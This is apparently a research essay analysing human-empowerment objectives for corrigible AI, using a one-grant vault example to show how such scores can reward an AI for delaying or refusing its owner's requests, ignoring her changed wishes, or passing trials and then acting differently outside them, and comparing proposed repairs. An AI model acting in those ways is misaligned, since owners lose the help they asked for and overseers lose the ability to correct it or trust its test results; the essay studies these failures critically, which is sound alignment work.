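L counts a person's power at every future time, the same feature that led Harms's average to reward an AI for refusing orders. Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to delay carrying out an irreversible order but eventually obey, because if it never obeyed, the person couldn't have reached the order's goal. They don't test this on something that can be used only once, so the calculations below are not theirs.

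Suppose the vault holds one grant, and G contains one goal for each of the ten projects and an eleventh for keeping the money, which the owner achieves as long as the vault is shut. Let ζ = 2, ξ = η = ρ = 1, and γ_h = γ_r = 0.99 per day.

On Monday, the owner asks for project 3, and the AI has made no promises. The AI's rule for choosing an action depends only on her power in the states that come next. If the AI funds project 3, one goal is achieved and the other ten are out of reach, so she has 0 bits of power from then on. If it keeps the vault shut, she has at least 0 bits, and more if there is any chance that the vault will open later. The AI therefore never gains by opening the vault. Refusing reduces the power she had when she asked, but the rule doesn't count power in past states. The AI also has no reason to fund project 3 instead of project 7, because either one leaves her with 0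 bits.

Heitzig and Potham's argument that the AI will eventually obey therefore depends on promises. If the AI can commit itself before the human asks, a promise to fund her choice gives her more power from then on, so the AI has a reason to make one. But it also has to decide when to fund her choice. Suppose it names a single day on which it will fund whatever she then asks for.

| When the AI funds her choice | Her power on the first day | Score L (higher is better) |
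|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 3.4 bits | −6.63 |
| After 30 days | 2.7 bits | −6.27 |
| After 118 days | 0.95 bits | −5.71 |
| After 365 days | 0.01 bits | −6.50 |
| Never | 0 bits | −6.64 |

Never opening the vault gets the lowest score, so the measure doesn't reward permanent hoarding. But funding her choice promptly scores almost as low, and worse than waiting a year. The best wait is nearly four months, because she keeps some power over all ten projects until the vault opens and has none afterwards. If she were much less patient, so that each day of delay reduced her capability by 10 percent, the best wait would still be three weeks. The AI would prefer waiting two days to waiting one unless it gave each day less than about 0.2 percent of the weight of the day before.

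The soft choice of actions doesn't solve this. With β = 5, as in the experiment with the key, the AI would offer the 118-day wait about 25 times as often as the one-day wait. A lower β would make prompt help more likely, but only by making the AI's choices more random. The effect is worse without promises. Each day, the AI can then fund one of the ten projects or wait, and all eleven options score nearly the same. With β = 5, it would choose among them almost evenly, and about four times in five it would fund a project that the owner hadn't asked for.

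Waiting for her goals to change is a separate problem. The AI observes only states and behavior, but it can still notice when her requests change. It gains little by refusing only project 3, though, because it expects that she could ask for any of the projects tomorrow, whatever she has asked for before. Her actual goal also has little protection when G is large, as under J.

The AI's inability to predict her requests protects her here. If its model of her behavior became good enough to predict that she would keep asking for project 3, it could promise to fund any project except that one. The vault would never open, but she would seem to have about 3.3 bits of power every day, because she could get any of the other nine projects by asking. This policy scores −3.35, far better than anything in the table. As with Harms's average, the AI gains by refusing the one request that she actually makes.

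### Limits that Heitzig and Potham acknowledge

The 2026 paper calls for thorough, independent attempts to break the approach. The main risk it identifies is that an AI might end up with a convenient but inaccurate model of the world, especially of how people behave, and could therefore overestimate how powerful people are. The paper also notes that the AI's policy affects the human power it is trying to maximize, and cites research on learning problems of this kind.

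The list of goals can also distort the measure. If designers divide some goals into many variations and others into few, the finely divided goals get too much weight, much as empowerment overvalued the lamp with 1,024 shades. The paper suggests making every possible state a goal, which avoids choosing a list but makes the result depend on how finely the model divides the world.

Heitzig and Potham also consider letting the AI gradually learn what people want and give those goals more weight. That would help someone whose actual goal barely counts, but it could bring back the problem of fully updated deference. Another idea is to use the measure as a limit, so that the AI may help its user in other ways as long as human power doesn't fall in the long run. In the vault example, that rule would forbid the AI from funding anything.

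To stop people from depending too heavily on the AI, the paper suggests having it assume a small chance that it will become corrupted. In its calculations, the AI would then multiply human power by −1 for the time after the corruption. This might also give it a reason to leave the destroy button working, though the paper doesn't examine that. The minus sign should also be handled with the care that Harms urged after his own formula failed.

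The theory assumes that the world is finite, that it never returns to an earlier state, and that the AI can model it. The 2025 paper shows that in worlds with loops, the equations can have several solutions, and it is unclear whether the AI's learning would settle on one. Neither paper includes tests with real people. The 2026 paper announces a companion paper on estimating the measure in large environments and testing it, but the companion doesn't appear to have been published yet.

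## Ways of defining the hypothetical change of goal

Ngo, Harms, and Heitzig and Potham all measure a person's power by supposing that she wants something else, and each of their measures can reward an AI for failing her. This supposition can be made in more than one way. Ngo's definition doesn't specify when her goal changes or what else changes with it, and the best policy depends on these choices.

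Suppose the vault example has ten equally weighted projects and the imposed goal arrives tomorrow. Waiting a day then scores best and funding project 3 today scores worst, even though the owner has wanted project 3 for years. This ranking depends on four conditions: the measure counts only cases with an imposed goal, the AI can see the change, the owner's actual goal has little weight, and helping her now uses up something the AI will need later. A repair has to remove at least one of these conditions or stop the AI from exploiting them.

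### Setting the goal before the AI meets her

The simplest repair is to impose the hypothetical goal on the owner before the AI first has contact with her. Ngo's first wording, which is about how the owner would do if her goal had come from G, allows this reading. In each hypothetical case, the owner then asks for the same project from the first day, so there is no change for the AI to detect. Funding her request at once scores 1. If each day of delay reduces a project's value by 1 percent, waiting a day scores 0.99, so the AI has no reason to wait.

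However, an intervention doesn't change anything that happened before it, so her past no longer fits her goal. Suppose the AI finds an old letter in which she promised her money to project 3. Her requests contradict the letter in nine of the ten cases, so a policy of helping her only in those cases scores 0.9. As before, an exact maximizer would help her in every case, but an approximate one might not if G is large.

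The designer could impose the goal at birth, so that she would have written a different letter. But someone who had wanted project 7 since childhood might have trained for it for years, or might never have earned the money in the vault. J would then measure the effects of a whole different life as well as those of the AI's help.

A more serious problem is that J no longer covers what happens when she changes her mind. An AI that treats her first request as final and ignores every later one also scores 1 if she never misspeaks, because in the hypothetical cases she keeps the imposed goal for good. A corrigible AI has to respond when people correct themselves, but J now does not reward this. Adding cases in which she changes her mind later would restore the reward, but also the reason to save the grant. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* restarts its calculation from every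 state and assumes that each possible goal, in turn, holds from then on. That covers later requests, but the new goal can again conflict with what she did before.

### Changing her past as well

A designer could also include a cause for the imposed goal. For example, if the owner had wanted project 7, perhaps she would have had a teacher who worked on it. Counterfactuals that change earlier facts to explain a later one are called *backtracking*.

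*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) explains that the alternatives come from a dilemma. In a deterministic world, the laws of nature and the starting conditions settle everything that happens, so a person could have wanted something else only if a law had been broken or the starting conditions had been different. The philosopher David Lewis chose the first option. He imagined a "small miracle" that brings about the change and leaves nearly all of the past alone. Pearl's interventions also take this option, since they replace one causal rule and keep the background conditions as they were. Backtracking takes the second option, keeping the causal rules and changing the background conditions.

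Their main example has three variables, which we can read as a girl's musical training, her desire to be a musician, and her skill:

desire = training + temperament

skill = training + desire + luck

Suppose her training is 1, her desire 2 and her skill 2. Her temperament must then be 1 and her luck −1. How skilled would she have been if her desire had been 3?

| What makes her desire 3 | Training | Temperament | Skill |
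|---|---|---|---|
| An intervention | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| A different temperament | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| More training | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Some of each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The last three rows all satisfy the equations, as do infinitely many others. To choose among them, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a probability distribution over alternative backgrounds, which would normally give more probability to those close to the real one. The most likely skill is 3.5 if training and temperament are equally easy to change, and it moves toward 3 if training is much harder to change.

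For the vault, backtracking solves the problem of the old letter. An owner who wants project 7 has always asked for it, so her letters and the AI's records agree. But the designer now has to decide what else would have been different, such as whether she would still have become rich with another teacher, and whether anyone would have built this AI. Some goals may also have no possible history. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that a backtracking counterfactual has no answer if the causal laws rule it out. If no upbringing could make a human value paperclips above everything, that goal drops out of G, which a designer might welcome.

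The greatest problem with backtracking is that it can confuse luck with power. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that backtracking counterfactuals can be the same whether X causes Y, Y causes X, or something else causes both. Suppose there are ten towns, and everyone in a given town wants the same project. An AI that always funds the favorite project of its owner's home town, whatever she asks for, scores 1 under backtracking, because giving her a different goal also gives her a different home town. An intervention changes her goal but not her town, so the AI scores 0.1. The intervention gives the better answer because her requests have no effect on what the AI funds.

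*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) contains a similar case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. If Billy hadn't thrown, Suzy's rock would still have broken the bottle. But if the closest case without Billy's throw is one where neither throws, the bottle survives, and Billy's throw counts as a cause.

Ordinary usage also favors interventions here, because power is a matter of effects. According to psychological research that von Kügelgen and colleagues cite, most people don't backtrack when asked about the effects of a counterfactual state, but they are more likely to when asked what would have caused it.

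*Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow 2022) looks for an alternative to both, because each leads to bad bets. Suppose you are certain that nothing ever breaks the laws of nature. Bet A pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is one. Bet B pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is one. You should clearly take A. But suppose that choosing differently would have required a miracle. If you are going to take A, you conclude that B would have paid $11, and if you are going to take B, you conclude that A would have paid nothing. Either way B looks better, so a standard form of causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they would bring about, recommends it. Backtracking leads to the same mistake with a bet on the starting conditions of the universe. Taylor's AI makes a similar mistake when it overpays for tickets.

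Gallow proposes a theory on which, if you had chosen differently, the laws would have held and the starting conditions would have been the same. This requires rejecting a principle that standard theories accept, that if two things would each have been true, so would anything that follows from them together. It is hard to see how a designer could use this theory to calculate J, because the calculation has to give the AI a complete history to respond to, and that history must either account for the owner's goal or fail to.

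### Keeping the change from the AI

A designer could hide the past from the AI instead of altering it. If the AI sees only today's request and no record of earlier ones, it can't tell that a request for project 7 is new. It scores 1 by funding the request and 0.99 by waiting a day. The mathematics allows this, since the interventions that Mishra and colleagues build from four basic types include removing one variable's influence on another.

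However, an AI that forgets every request can't ask the owner whether she has changed her mind, or notice that a stranger is using her password. It might also find traces of her earlier wishes elsewhere, such as a half-finished building for project 3.

Harms's objection to a similar repair of his own formula also applies here, because a policy chosen in a model without the link still has to run in a world that has it. The vault shows what can go wrong. Suppose the designer selects a policy using a model in which the AI's records are always blank. Two of the candidates are:

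- Fund whatever she asks for.
- Fund whatever she asks for, unless the records show that she has asked for it before.

Both policies score 1 because the records in the designer's model never show anything, so the designer has no reason within the model to prefer the first policy. But the real records show years of requests for project 3, which the second policy never funds. To favor the first policy, the designer would have to train or test the AI with real records and teach it to ignore them, which is the work the repair was supposed to avoid.

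### Giving her actual goal a fixed weight

A designer can also leave the change visible and make the owner's actual goal count for more. Suppose project 3, her actual goal, has weight w in G, and the other nine projects share the rest equally. An AI that acts only when it sees a change then scores 1 − w, which is 0.9 if w is 0.1 and 0.1 if w is 0.9. With a large enough w, neglecting her scores much lower than helping her. Krakovna and colleagues used the same idea when they rewarded an agent for its current task as well as for possible future ones.

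Too large a weight makes the AI stop listening, however. Suppose the owner presses the wrong button one time in ten, and is then equally likely to press any of the other nine. The vault is still full tomorrow, and she presses the button for project 7. Perhaps she wants project 7, or perhaps she wants project 3 and her finger slipped. Funding project 7 scores higher than funding project 3 only if

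(1 − w)/9 × 0.9 > w × 0.1/9

which means that w must be below 0.9. In general, the AI obeys only while w is less than the probability that she presses the right button, however many projects there are. Above that, it funds project 3 whatever she asks for. This is the problem of fully updated deference again, except that the designer has supplied the AI's confidence in advance.

The last day of delay is also difficult to remove. With a loss of 1 percent a day, funding project 3 today scores w, while waiting and then obeying her scores 0.99 × 0.9, or 0.891. So the AI would both help her today and obey a different request tomorrow only if the weight were between 0.891 and 0.9, and nobody could choose a weight that precisely.

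A moderate weight is still useful. With w at 0.5, the AI would obey her and wouldn't ignore her for long.

But somebody has to know that the owner wants project 3. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* avoids the question because, according to work it cites, human goals change, we can't identify them, and any prediction of them remains uncertain. If the designer mistakenly puts half the weight on project 4, the AI may fund project 4 while the owner is asking for project 3. If the weight instead follows whatever she wants at the time, the AI can raise its score by getting her to want something easy.

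### Choosing the policy before or after the intervention

Causal games offer another approach, because they can represent whether an agent knows about an intervention when it chooses its policy. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* illustrates this with a worker who may go to university and a firm with an automated hiring system whose only information about her is whether she went. Half of all workers are hard-working and half are lazy. A job adds 5 to a worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy.

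In one equilibrium, meaning a set of policies that no one gains by abandoning alone, all workers go to university and a firm's hiring system hires those who went. If someone forces a worker to go without the system's knowledge, she gets the job and her average payoff is 3.5. If the system instead learns, before choosing its policy, that a lottery will decide who goes, it can't infer a worker's character from attendance. Its best policy is then to hire everyone, and workers' average payoff is 4.25. The difference comes from what the agents know when they choose their policies, not from the order in which they move.

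An AI that maximizes J is like the firm that knows about the lottery. Engineers could instead use J only to measure an AI whose policy they have already frozen. All four premises would still hold, but nothing would have selected the AI for exploiting them. But the engineers would need some other kind of training to make the AI corrigible.

J would also be a poor test if engineers imposed the goal tomorrow. An AI that promptly does whatever the owner asks would fund project 3 today and score 0.1, while one that happened to wait a day would score 1. To test the AI fairly, engineers would have to impose each goal before the AI receives its first request.

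Freezing the policy achieves little if engineers then use the scores to choose which AI to keep. Kenton and colleagues similarly point out that an existing thermostat doesn't adapt if someone changes the heater so that it cools the room, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. They count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it, and the same usually goes for a frozen policy and its training. Suppose one trained AI in a thousand happens to follow a waiting policy. If engineers train a thousand AIs and keep the one with the highest J, they have a 63 percent chance of keeping a waiting policy, even if they freeze each AI before measuring it. A capable AI might also adapt without further training, for example by reading a description of the test.

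### Giving real people the goals

Engineers could replace the hypothetical cases with real ones by recruiting volunteers, assigning each a project at random, and paying those whose project is funded.

The timing of the assignment would affect what the AI learns. In Kenton and colleagues' example of a mouse on ice, the mouse can learn from earlier runs to adapt if someone moves the cheese in every run, but not if someone moves it in a single run after the mouse has finished learning. Similarly, if every volunteer switches projects on the second morning, an AI that learns from the trials will learn to wait until then. If the volunteers get their projects before they meet the AI and keep them, it will learn to fund the first request. Engineers could then have a few volunteers switch projects after training, to see whether the AI obeys people who change their minds unexpectedly.

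Trials could also show how people pursue different goals. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that we can't infer both what a person wants and how well she pursues it from her behavior alone. In a trial, engineers assign the volunteer's goal, so they can count how often she presses the right button.

But a volunteer with an assigned project mainly wants the fee. She won't devote years to the project or risk her savings on it, so the trials provide little evidence about people who would. Engineers also couldn't ethically assign dangerous goals. Rare failures would be easy to miss, since even 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 1 percent. And an AI that recognized the trials could behave differently outside them.

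Trials would be especially misleading for an AI that maximizes Harms's original formula. The ruin policy obeys people whose actions don't match their values, as is usually true of volunteers who ask for an assigned project. If the AI could tell what the volunteers valued, it could pass almost every trial and then ruin the world for people acting on their own values.

### Optimizing less hard

Ngo suggested two changes to the optimizer rather than to the hypothetical, one of which was to use a quantilizer. Jessica Taylor, who designed the button with the die, introduced quantilizers in a paper, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes them as an error-tolerant framework for software agents. Her example of the danger of maximizing was an agent that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

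A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability of each option under some trusted process, such as human behavior. It ranks the options by score, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction. The exact definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) divides the base probability of each option above the cutoff by q, and shares the remaining probability among options tied at the cutoff in proportion to their base probabilities. So no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

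Suppose 90 percent of human assistants looking after the vault would fund project 3 today, 9 percent would wait a day, and 1 percent would ignore the owner unless her wishes changed. The AI ranks these policies by J, and waiting a day scores highest while funding today scores lowest.

| Fraction kept (q) | Fund project 3 today | Wait a day | Ignore her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90% | 9% | 1% |
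| 50% | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| 10% | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| 5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Quantilizing limits the damage only because few of these assistants would ignore her, and it makes delay much more common. The forum post *when to use quantilization* gives a condition that explains why. People who write a reward may forget some possible failures, but they shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. J fails this condition because it leaves out the harm that delay does to the real owner, and 9 percent of the assistants delay.

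The method therefore needs a base distribution in which harmful policies are rare. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, and raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. If the base were random computer programs instead of human assistants, ignoring the owner might not be rare. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilizers to perform significantly worse because they restrict an agent's planning in every task, and doesn't expect them to be worth the lost performance.

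Ngo also suggested optimizing under pessimistic assumptions, but he didn't specify which ones. One could score each policy by the worst date on which the imposed goal could arrive. If the AI waits n days and then funds project 3, the worst date is just afterwards, and with a loss of 1 percent a day the score is 0.1 × 0.99ⁿ. If it waits forever, the goal could arrive so late that funding it is worth almost nothing. The AI therefore does best by funding project 3 today.

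This removes the delay, but the margin is small when G is large. With a million goals, funding project 3 today scores 0.000001 and waiting a year scores even less, so an imprecise optimizer could easily confuse the two. Pessimism about the goals themselves would be worse, because if G contained one impossible goal, every policy would score zero in the worst case and the AI would have no reason to do anything.

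*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* offers another kind of pessimism, in which the AI allows for a small chance of its own corruption. In the vault example with an open date, an AI that expected a 1 percent chance each day of turning against its owner would wait 149 days instead of 218.

### The repairs compared

No repair removes the fourth premise, because the vault holds only one grant no matter how the designer defines the hypothetical. The last column of the table shows whether each repair has been published or is a new application of published ideas.

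| Repair | Premise removed | Main cost | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the goal before first contact | The AI can see the change | Her past doesn't fit, and the AI gets no credit for responding when she changes her mind | Only implicitly, in Ngo's first wording |
| Change her past too | The AI can see the change | It is unclear what else changes, and luck can count as power | New application; the theory is from von Kügelgen and colleagues |
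| Hide the change | The AI can see the change | The AI loses its memory, or its behavior is unpredictable when it does see her past | Harms considered a version for his own formula |
| Give her actual goal weight w | Her actual goal has little weight | Someone must identify the goal, and the AI stops obeying if w is too large | Krakovna and colleagues used a version to limit side effects |
| Calculate J only after freezing the policy | None, but nothing selects for waiting | J no longer supplies the AI's goal, and selecting by score brings waiting back | New application; the distinction is from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* |
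| Assign goals to real people | The AI can see the change, if volunteers get their goals before first contact | Paid goals aren't like real ones, and trials miss rare failures | New application |
| Quantilize | None | It needs a trustworthy base distribution and lowers performance | Ngo suggested it |
| Assume the worst | None, but the AI may stop waiting | The margin is tiny if G is large, and one impossible goal can leave the AI with no reason to act | Ngo suggested it without details |
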